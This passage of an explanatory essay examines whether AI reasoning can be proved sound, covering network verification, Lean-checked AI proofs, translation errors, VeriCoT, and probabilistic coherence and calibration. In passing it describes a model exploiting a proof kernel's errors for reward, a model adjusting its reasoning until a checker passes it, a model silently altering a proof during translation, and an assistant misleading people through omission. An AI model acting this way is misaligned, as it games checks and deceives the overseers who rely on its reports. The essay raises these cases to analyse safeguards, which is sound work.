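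Tegmark and Omohundro, whose scheme relies on this approach, acknowledge that the networks have learned much that programmers don't know. No handwritten program translates, generates images or holds a conversation as well as a trained network. These skills may rest on compact algorithms that nobody has found. If they depend instead on millions of small regularities, a program that reproduced them faithfully would be about as long and unreadable as the network's weights.

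An intermediate option is to translate the network into a simpler kind of machine. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating transformers to weighted automata, which read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed number of states and give the whole string a weight. As motivation, it notes that models with high benchmark scores still fail on simple inductive reasoning.

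### Scale and specification

These methods face two obstacles to proving that an AI's beliefs are sound. The engineering distinction between verification and validation helps to separate them. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and other experts, describes verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as the question "did I build the right system?"

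The difficulties so far mostly concern verification, above all its scale. Networks are large, bounds become loose, and the number of cases to check grows. Further progress on these problems is possible, as the history of ACAS Xu shows.

Even if a verifier could instantly settle any precise question about a network of any size, someone would still have to write "believes only truths" as a condition on a language model's outputs before the verifier could check it. Con-leche's specification was short because Lean defines "proof" and "False" exactly. A specification for "asserts only truths" would have to define which sentences count as assertions and when they are true. For sentences about the world, defining truth would require a formal description of the world.

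Consistency is also hard to specify, even though it doesn't require a definition of truth. The specification would have to define when any two English sentences contradict each other, however they are worded. It would also have to define what a model believes if it answers "yes" to a question 70 percent of the time and "no" the rest.

A narrow specification could require that, when asked to add any two whole numbers below 1,000, a model gives the right answer with a probability of at least 0.9. There are a million such questions. Wadhwa and colleagues verified 300 prompts in under 25 minutes on one or two processors. At that rate, a million would take about 58 days, so it is already practical to check this specification if the sums are no harder to verify than their prompts. But this covers only one wording of the question, and each additional wording would need another million checks. This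 kind of specification also needs a formula for the right answers, and there is none for questions such as "Is this medicine safe during pregnancy?"

When researchers lack a formal definition of a property, they often use another network in its place. BEAVER checks for toxicity with a trained classifier called Detoxify, so it bounds the probability that one network's output passes another network's check. One benchmark in the competition concerns a network that generates pictures of a car at a requested distance. The specification requires the car to appear at that distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. A proof that relies on a second network can be correct even when that network's output is wrong.

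### Will AI supply the proofs?

Optimists reply that AI will write both the replacement programs and the proofs about them. As evidence of progress, Tegmark and Omohundro note that in 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in a Metamath collection, and that by 2022 a Meta system had reached 82.6 percent. AI has since written Lean proofs millions of lines long, as well as con-leche and its consistency proof.

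The competition results also support this. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, solved 3,108 problems in the main track with no incorrect answers. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It finished ahead of tools that research groups had been developing for years.

This is good evidence that AI can make scale less of an obstacle. Stronger evidence would be a strict proof about a current language model that covers every prompt in a large, realistic set, or classifiers whose provable accuracy comes close to their ordinary accuracy. It would also help if verifiers produced a checkable proof each time they reported that a property holds, because then it wouldn't matter that an AI had written the verifiers.

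The claim about replacement programs has less evidence. Con-leche and Vibecheck perform tasks that people already knew how to program. Stronger evidence would be a readable, verified program that matches a trained network at something nobody has managed to program by hand, such as translation or recognising objects in photographs. Even then, "matches" would need a careful definition, because performance on these tasks is usually measured by a score on test examples, which is not a specification that anyone could prove a program meets.

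People would still have to decide on the specifications. Some are easy to state. For example, one of the first projects Tegmark and Omohundro propose is to prove that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also say that anyone who wants to be sure an AI "never lies" must run only versions that provably obey that rule. But that proof would need a formal definition of lying, and therefore of what the AI believes.

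## Is it enough to check each conclusion instead of the reasoner?

An unverified language model wrote con-leche's consistency proof, but people can rely on the proof because a separate checker verified every step. An AI's beliefs could work the same way. Any system, however unreliable, could propose a statement, but the statement would count as a belief only if it came with a proof that a small checker accepts. Nobody would then have to analyse a neural network's weights or define what the network believes.

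### From LCF to language models

In the 1970s, Robin Milner and colleagues at Edinburgh built this idea into a theorem prover called LCF. They designed a programming language for it, ML, that can treat theorems as a protected kind of data. A program can store theorems, but it can make a new one only by calling one of a few functions that each apply a rule of inference. The function for modus ponens takes the theorems "if A then B" and A, and returns the theorem B. If a program gives it "if A then B" and B instead, it returns an error. A badly written search program may therefore run forever or find nothing, but it can't produce a theorem that the rules don't allow unless those functions or ML itself are faulty. The theorem provers HOL Light and Isabelle still work this way.

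Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, applies the idea to programs from strangers. One of their examples was a packet filter, a small program that an operating system runs on every message arriving from a network. The operating system sets a safety policy: a filter may read only the message and its own working memory, and may write only to that memory. It handles a new filter in three steps:

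1. It works out, from the filter's code, a logical statement that guarantees obedience to the policy if it is true.
2. It checks that the proof supplied with the filter proves that statement.
3. If the proof is valid, it runs the filter at full speed without monitoring it.

Because the operating system works out the statement itself, a sender gains nothing by attaching a valid proof of something else.

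An untrusted language model can write a proof in Lean, read the errors that Lean reports and try again until the kernel accepts the proof. In *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call the small kernel a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics.

The method is practical because checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one. If ten steps are possible at each point in a derivation, there are 10²⁰ derivations of 20 steps. A blind search might have to try most of them, whereas a checker only has to compare 20 lines with the rules. For a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA), a short program can check any finished proof, even though no program can decide for every sentence whether a proof exists.

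Checking a long proof still takes a lot of computing, and AI writes very long proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, is 500,000 lines long and took people about 20 work-years to write, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the Xena blog, ran out of memory when he tried to compile them, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

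### Buzzard's four questions

In November, Buzzard published four questions to ask when someone announces that Lean has checked a theorem, particularly if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid?

He illustrates the first with a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be grammatical.

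This mistake does little harm because a false statement has no valid proof, so a checker gives some protection against translations that claim too much. Translations that claim too little are more dangerous because a checker gives no protection against them. If a slip had restricted n to multiples of 4, for example, the statement would be true, Fermat himself knew how to prove it, and Lean would accept a proof of it under the name "Fermat's Last Theorem".

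Sometimes the main evidence that a formal statement is right is that it has been proved. A company called Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a group in the list were defined wrongly, the real group would be missing and the theorem would be false, so the proof is good evidence against that kind of error. But it is no evidence against a definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

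### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because its statement is short and was already in Lean's library. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The Lean version also excludes the number 1. The zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must return something for every input, so the library assigns a value by convention.

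*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared, so Alpöge couldn't have worded the statement to suit the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.

One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions:

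| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Right statement? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the library's version |
| Does it compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to the library's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it |

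Comparator, one of the two matching tools, takes a file that states the theorem without proving it, another that contains the proof, and a list of permitted axioms, according to its page on Lean's package site. Without such a tool, an AI could prove a theorem that only resembles the intended one, or add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

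Sutherland also recorded that con-leche went through 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, while nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. Two failures delayed the check but didn't prevent it. The copy of con-leche that came with Lean declined the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition, so Sutherland had to use a newer version. Lean4lean ran out of steps on five of the 175,187 files until he raised its limit.

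KIberblick noted that nobody had yet understood the proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority, and that mathematicians should still study a proof until it convinces them. He has a point about mathematics, whose aim is understanding. But if the question is only whether a belief is true, this authority is unusually open, because anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and repeat con-leche's check.

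### 722 papers

The evidence from OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers on 6 October is more mixed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model, which Friedman says spent an average of three hours on each. Buzzard writes that around 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, but the 290 he counts are 40 percent of the 722.

In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. That leaves about 252 papers, or 35 percent of the release, whose main theorem Lean might have checked. Buzzard says nobody has yet worked through his questions for many of them, though he has no reason to expect any to fail.

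A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. This is weak evidence that checked papers are more reliable. If papers with Lean code were retracted at the same rate as those without it, we would expect only two retractions among them, so finding none could easily be luck.

Some mathematicians already hold back results until the check is complete. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster released three results on fluid equations with Lean proofs in September but withheld a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

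### Is faithful translation impossible?

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) see translation as the weak point of the whole method. They gave ChatGPT a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result even though the original argument was wrong.

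Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, under an outside force, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so establishes less. Lean therefore supports the written proof less than readers might assume. But the researchers accept that the Lean code shows the theorem itself is correct, which is all a gate for beliefs requires.

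Their mathematical result is more of a threat, because it concerns the meaning of what someone wants to translate. Imagine a textbook that numbers all the polynomials in n and nine other variables with whole-number coefficients. For one of these polynomials, it defines N as the smallest n for which no natural numbers x₁ to x₉ make the polynomial equal to 0. It then defines r as 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if N exists, but if every n has a solution, there is no N and the remark isn't about any number.

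Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every polynomial in the list, whether N exists. This remains true even if the program can look up the answer to any halting question:

1. For each polynomial, there is a program that takes n, searches for a solution and stops if it finds one. N exists exactly when this program runs forever on some input.
2. By a classical theorem about polynomial equations, every program corresponds to some polynomial in this way. So deciding whether N always exists means deciding, for any program, whether some input makes it run forever.
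3. Looking up halting questions settles one input at a time. If the program halts on every input, going through them never ends, and a standard result shows that no cleverer method works in all cases.

More elaborate definitions make the problem harder still, without limit. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

Like Rice's theorem, this theorem applies to a single program that must answer correctly in every case, so it doesn't cover a translator that may answer "don't know". It also doesn't show that any particular sentence is hard to translate. In one of the paper's examples, the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. Setting x₁ to n and x₂ to 0 always gives a solution, so N plainly doesn't exist.

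The example shows how a bad translation can pass Lean's check. Lean's library has an operation that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this operation makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean then accepts the remark about a number that was never properly defined in the textbook.

But a better translation doesn't require anyone to know whether N exists. In 1905 Bertrand Russell proposed reading "the present King of France is bald" as "there is exactly one present King of France, and he is bald", which has a clear meaning whether or not France has a king. The textbook's remark can likewise become "there is a smallest such n, and the equation holds for the r defined from it". If there is no such n, this statement is false, the kernel accepts no proof of it, and the system forms no belief. The hard question of whether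 N exists now arises during proof search, where failure is harmless, instead of during translation.

Ordinary mistranslation is the more serious problem in practice. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Jack McCarthy examined one of the books, for which Meta reported success on 56 percent of the target statements, and could not find a statement without a fatal error. The project had mostly used other AI models to judge whether the translations were faithful. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit of miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, that found systematic differences between the original problems and their Lean versions. Careful people can prevent such errors when translating one famous conjecture, but an AI that forms thousands of beliefs a day would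 need thousands of translations, and people could read only a few of them.

### Checking everyday reasoning

Outside mathematics, there is no vetted library to supply definitions and premises. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, let a language model supply them. Their system examines the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and treats each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula.
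2. The solver z3 tests whether the formula contradicts the formulas accepted so far or follows from them.
3. If it does neither, the language model suggests premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and z3 tests whether the step follows with their help.
4. A language model can also judge whether the suggested premises are acceptable.

In their example, a document's rule is that a child qualifies for a benefit if under 21 and living with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The reasoning includes the step that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, which doesn't yet follow because nothing so far connects birth years with ages. The model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and z3 accepts the step. z3 can then use the document's rule to derive that Charlie qualifies.

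If the step had said "at most 15", z3 would not report a contradiction, contrary to what Feng and colleagues say, because someone aged at most 15 is also aged at most 18. The step would fail only if the language model found no acceptable premise to support it, so the outcome depends on the model's judgement as well as on logic.

They tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024:

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Wrong answers among those that passed | Wrong answers overall |
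|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with stated rules | 45.2% | 5.9% | 24.2% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 13.0% | 20.0% |

On the logic puzzles, where the text contains all the rules, passing the check is a strong sign that the answer is right. On the biomedical questions it is a very weak sign, since the error rate falls only from 18.6 to 15.7 percent. The check also rejects the reasoning behind many correct answers, as it did in 60 of every 100 biomedical questions.

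When the model was allowed to revise rejected reasoning on the logic puzzles, the share of answers that passed rose to 60.1 percent, but the error rate among those that passed also rose, from 5.9 to 9.9 percent. A model that can keep adjusting its reasoning until it passes may simply find premises the solver accepts.

Current models would surely translate better than one from 2024, but they would still have to supply the premises, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be wrong. The premises also change from one question to the next. VeriCoT starts each chain of reasoning with no premises and tests only whether those in the chain are consistent with each other, so two chains can both pass and reach contradictory conclusions. In Lean, theorems proved from the same axioms can't contradict each other as long as the logic and those axioms are consistent.

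### Beyond the reach of a checker

Many useful beliefs have no proof. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, reports mathematician Olga Holtz's remark that verification in Lean can't settle who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes result, or whether the process of discovery was fair. The answers depend on what people and companies did in 2026, which can't be derived from the axioms of mathematics. An AI limited to proved statements couldn't answer such questions, and one that added evidence as premises could be no more reliable than that evidence.

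A checker also can't detect omissions. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and organised the published results into 372 groups. Checking the published proofs reveals nothing about the problems the model failed to solve. Omissions can mislead people even when every statement is true. For example, an assistant could prove ten advantages of a plan, leave out its proof that the plan exceeds the budget, and pass every check.

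Finally, a system can do harm before the checker runs. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so Buzzard compiled Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, in case it contained commands to delete his files. The Lean community checked the Riemann proof from an exported file that contained only data, so malicious code could not interfere with the check. Proof-carrying code protects against harmful actions only if the actions can wait for the check and someone can state in logic what would make them safe.

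### What is left to prove in advance

When conclusions come with proofs, nobody has to verify the system that found them. If people accept only what the checker passes, the reasoning system they rely on consists of the checker, its rules and its axioms, and the language model only searches for derivations. Advance proof is still useful for this smaller system. Con-leche's consistency theorem is one such proof, and it applies to every derivation con-leche will ever accept, including those by future models.

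The LCF proof assistant mainly had to stop honest mistakes by its users. A model trained to get proofs accepted could earn the same reward by exploiting an error in the kernel as by finding a valid proof, so a theorem ruling out such errors becomes more valuable as models improve.

Proving the reasoner correct is still better when failing to get an answer would be a serious problem. The verified reasoner for ALC always finishes with the right answer, whereas a language model may never produce a proof, even if a perfect checker reviews its output.

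## What can be proved in advance about beliefs held with probabilities?

A system that believes only what it can prove can't form a belief about whether it will rain tomorrow. It can't rely on unproved mathematics either. A commenter in the forum thread *AI reflection problem* notes that a machine that requires proof could not even tentatively use RSA encryption without a proof that RSA is unbreakable. A system can hold such beliefs with probabilities instead, but a belief held at 70 percent is not simply true or false, so the usual definitions of consistency and soundness don't apply without changes.

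For beliefs held with probabilities, coherence replaces consistency and requires the probabilities to be compatible with one another. Statisticians replace soundness with either calibration, which requires probabilities to match how often things happen, or convergence to the truth as evidence accumulates.

### Coherence and sure losses

Suppose the riverside reasoner gives a probability of 0.6 to "the meadow will flood tomorrow" and 0.5 to "the meadow will not flood tomorrow". Suppose also that each probability is the price in dollars at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Someone sells it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the reasoner loses 10 cents whether or not the meadow floods. If its probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the other person would buy both tickets from it for 90 cents and collect $1.

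Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets to justify the laws of probability. Probabilities are coherent if none is negative, certainties get 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible statements is true equals the sum of their probabilities. If a system buys and sells bets at prices set by its probabilities, some combination of bets guarantees it a loss if and only if those probabilities are incoherent.

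Coherence is easy to prove in advance for a small reasoner. The five basic statements about the river allow 32 combinations of true and false. The reasoner can store a nonnegative number for each combination, with the numbers adding up to 1. It finds the probability of a statement by adding the numbers for the combinations that make the statement true. When a sensor reports something, the reasoner sets the combinations that conflict with the report to 0 and rescales the rest. Its beliefs stay coherent after any series of reports, unless a report had a probability of 0 beforehand.

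Coherent beliefs can be badly wrong, just as a consistent theory can. A reasoner with coherent beliefs could assign a 99 percent probability to a flood on every day of a dry summer.

Coherence is too strict a requirement for beliefs about arithmetic. It requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of a claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so before doing any calculation, a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

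### Calibration and convergence

A forecaster is calibrated, in the usual sense, if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. Panigrahy and Sharan's impossibility result uses a stricter definition. Calibration in the usual sense can be proved in advance without assuming anything about the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who adds some randomness to the forecasts can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of days, even one chosen by an opponent who has seen all the earlier forecasts.

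This guarantee is easy to achieve because it is weak. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every day is calibrated but never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can also cheat. If its "80 percent" claims come true too rarely, it can improve its record by assigning 80 percent to claims it is sure are true.

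Convergence results guarantee more, but they assume that one of the reasoner's hypotheses is true. A Bayesian reasoner starts by giving each of its hypotheses a probability, then shifts probability towards those that predicted the data well. Suppose one hypothesis gives the true chance of rain for every day, and the reasoner starts by giving it 1 percent. The reasoner's probability for any whole sequence of weather is then at least a hundredth of the probability under the true hypothesis. If each day's error is the difference between the reasoner's forecast and the true chance, this bound implies that the expected sum of the squared errors over all days is at most half the natural logarithm of 100, or about 2.3. An error of more than 20 percentage points adds over 0.04 to that sum, so the reasoner can expect fewer than 58 such errors, however long it runs.

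That is a real bound, and it applies from the first day. But if every hypothesis on the list is wrong, the bound disappears.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

A reasoner that knows enough arithmetic can form sentences about its own probabilities. Tarski showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences, because of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a partial workaround by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. A language can contain a symbol P for its own probabilities even though it can't contain its own truth predicate.

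Their reflection principle covers every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So if P(rain) is 0.7, the reasoner is certain that P(rain) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It need not be certain that P(rain) is exactly 0.7. This leeway, smaller than any fraction, removes the paradox. Take a sentence L equivalent to "P(L) < 0.5":

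1. If P(L) were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that. But that is what L states, so P(L) would be 1.
2. If P(L) were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0.
3. So P(L) is exactly 0.5. The reasoner is certain that P(L) lies within any given distance of 0.5, but not whether it falls just below. It gives "just below" a probability of 0.5, which is the right probability for L.

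If the principle used ≤ instead of <, the reasoner would be certain that P(L) equals 0.5 and therefore that L is false, and the contradiction would return.

The proof that suitable probabilities exist pairs each coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences with the set of all coherent assignments that describe it correctly. An assignment describes another correctly if it is certain of every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about the other. A fixed-point theorem then implies that some assignment belongs to its own set, which means it describes itself correctly. The theorem is related to the fact that an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal.

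The proof doesn't show how to find this assignment, and no algorithm can compute it. Suppose a program could calculate the probabilities to any precision. Another program could then use them to go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept each one or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences above 0. It would produce a consistent theory that extends Peano arithmetic (PA) and settles every sentence, which Gödel and Rosser showed no program can do.

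Later papers found further limits. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent assignment that obeys the principle gives all its probability to nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers". The sentence L suggests why. In any model where L is true, P(L) is below 0.5 by less than any ordinary fraction, and such a small gap can exist only in a model with extra numbers. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* reports that these assignments can't give any positive probability to the combination of their own coherence and an internal version of the principle. So a reasoner can obey the principle but can't believe in general that it does, which is much like the limit that Löb's theorem places on a theory.

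### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a method that a program could compute. Their reasoner, a logical inductor, revises its probabilities every day while a slow process lists theorems. Each sentence's probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders are programs that place orders each day based on that day's prices, and they must compute their strategy in time polynomial in the number of the day.

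A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues judge this by valuing the trader's shares in every way that the theorems listed so far allow. If "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the theorem appears. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If a theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, a trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5 for shares worth at least $10.

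The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. It weakens coherence, which rules out every sure loss, including those that would take too long to find. The algorithm that meets it does the following on day n:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient ones.
2. It copies each trader for every whole-dollar budget and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget.
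3. It combines the copies into one fund, where trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
4. It searches for prices at which the fund's orders for that day gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

Step 4 always succeeds because orders have to change continuously with prices. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the fund would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the fund buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain anything. The orders involve finitely many sentences, so a program can find prices close enough to these by trying one set after another.

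Over all days, the fund gains less than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 and so on, which adds up to $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the fund would exploit it too, so no efficient trader can.

Several theorems follow for a logical inductor that works from a consistent theory such as PA:

- **Coherence.** The price of each sentence settles down, and the final prices are coherent. Theorems end at 1 and disprovable sentences at 0.
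- **Calibration.** If prices near 80 percent keep recurring on sentences the theory can settle, and the share of those that are true settles down, it settles near 80 percent.
- **Consistency.** By day n, the price of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most 2ⁿ symbols" approaches 1, and the same holds with any computable function in place of 2ⁿ.
- **Self-trust.** Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that it will later give φ more than 95 percent, its present probability for φ on that supposition approaches at least 95 percent.

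The consistency theorem doesn't contradict Gödel. The probability of the sentence "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can't rule out a contradiction whose code is one of the extra numbers. The self-trust theorem uses a blurred threshold instead of a sharp one to accommodate liar sentences about future probabilities. The theorem comes close to what an agent needs to trust its successor, which is why *Understanding Trust* turns to logical induction.

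However, logical induction offers no useful bound at any finite time. Anyone can replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense, and the result still meets the criterion. Nor can a program calculate, for every provable sentence and every level below 100 percent, a deadline after which the sentence's price must stay above that level. Such deadlines would let a program decide whether any given sentence is provable in PA, which no program can do. The program would search for a proof and for a missed deadline at the same time, and it would eventually find one of them because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to a value below 100 percent.

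The particular algorithm above limits each trader's winnings, but the limits are too loose to help much. Trader number 100, with a budget of $1, could still win almost 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Estimates that new arguments can overturn

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) study a kind of reasoning that mathematicians use when they can't find a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates it with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about one x in 85 would start a twin pair, so there should be roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs.

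These estimates can turn out to be badly wrong when someone notices a connection they ignored. The argument also gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. Adding an argument may change the guess. Christiano and colleagues list six properties a good estimator should have, including respect for proofs and treating quantities as independent until an argument connects them, but they know of no estimator with all six.

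One failed method estimates each quantity as the midpoint of the bounds people have proved for it. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more about them, this method gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2. The four probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1, so the estimates are incoherent.

Löb's theorem may not apply to heuristic estimators. Its derivation works because a proof is final. Once a theory proves S, it can prove that it proves S, and nothing later can cancel either step. An estimate of 99 percent for S, however, can change when the estimator considers further arguments. Self-reference is also less of a problem for an estimator. Suppose a sentence says that the estimator, given the arguments in set A, assigns that same sentence a probability below one half. Whatever the estimator returns on set A will be a bad guess, but someone can add a record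 of that calculation as a new argument, and the estimator can then give the right answer without contradicting itself. None of this can be proved until someone defines a satisfactory estimator.

Even a satisfactory heuristic estimator would come with weaker guarantees than a proof. Christiano and colleagues don't require its estimates to be calibrated, and they expect that valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse. But heuristic arguments can cover statements that no one has proved, and the researchers think they could find convincing ones for over 75 percent of the unsolved problems in one list on number theory. For neural networks, such estimates could avoid the worst-case error bounds that accumulate in proofs.

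### Error rates for any network

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, already provides guarantees for learned components. The Washington Post used it on election night in 2020 to estimate ranges for the uncounted votes.

Suppose a network estimates the depth of the river from photographs of a gauge. An engineer who wants ranges that are right 90 percent of the time can proceed as follows:

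1. Collect 99 photographs that played no part in training, and measure the true depth for each.
2. Sort the network's 99 errors by size, ignoring whether the estimate was too high or too low.
3. Take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 12 centimetres.
4. For each new photograph, report the network's estimate plus or minus 12 centimetres.

If the network's estimate is 150 centimetres, the reported range is 138 to 162. The proof that such a range contains the true depth with a probability of at least 90 percent is short. Assume that the 99 photographs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It fits within the 12 centimetres if it is among the 90 smallest, which has a chance of 90 in 100. (Ties can only raise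 this.)

The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies equally to a network with billions of parameters. A bad network just gets wider ranges. For multiple-choice questions, a similar method returns a set of answers that contains the right one at the chosen rate.

But the 90 percent is an average over all photographs. If a tenth of them show floods, the ranges could be right for every other photograph and wrong for every flood. It is also an average over the possible sets of 99 photographs. With one particular set, the long-run rate usually falls between 84 and 96 percent.

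The guarantee fails without exchangeability. If someone knocks the camera so that every estimate rises by 30 centimetres, all the ranges that would have been right are now wrong. New conditions, or an opponent who picks the hardest photographs, can cause similar errors.

In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès found a partial remedy: widen the ranges after each miss and narrow them after each success. With a typical setting, the share of misses over 10,000 predictions is within one percentage point of the target, whatever the data. But the method must be given the true answer after each prediction, and it may reach its target with some ranges that contain every possible depth and others that contain none.

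### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system, Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. It would consider many theories at once, favour simple ones that fit the data, and weigh them all when answering a question. The resulting probabilities are called the Bayesian posterior.

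*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training in more detail. An article that calls a drug safe enters the data as "the author wrote that the drug is safe". "The drug is safe" becomes a separate statement whose probability the network must estimate, so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. The paper sets requirements for converting text this way but doesn't include a program to do it.

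Bengio and colleagues assume the most important step in their argument for accuracy, that training brings the network's answers close to the posterior on nearly all questions. From this, they prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. If the network gives a statement a probability over 99.5 percent while the posterior gives it under 99 percent, the two differ by more than half a percentage point, and by assumption such differences become rare. The result holds only in the limit of unlimited computation. The posterior may itself be wrong if the data are poor.

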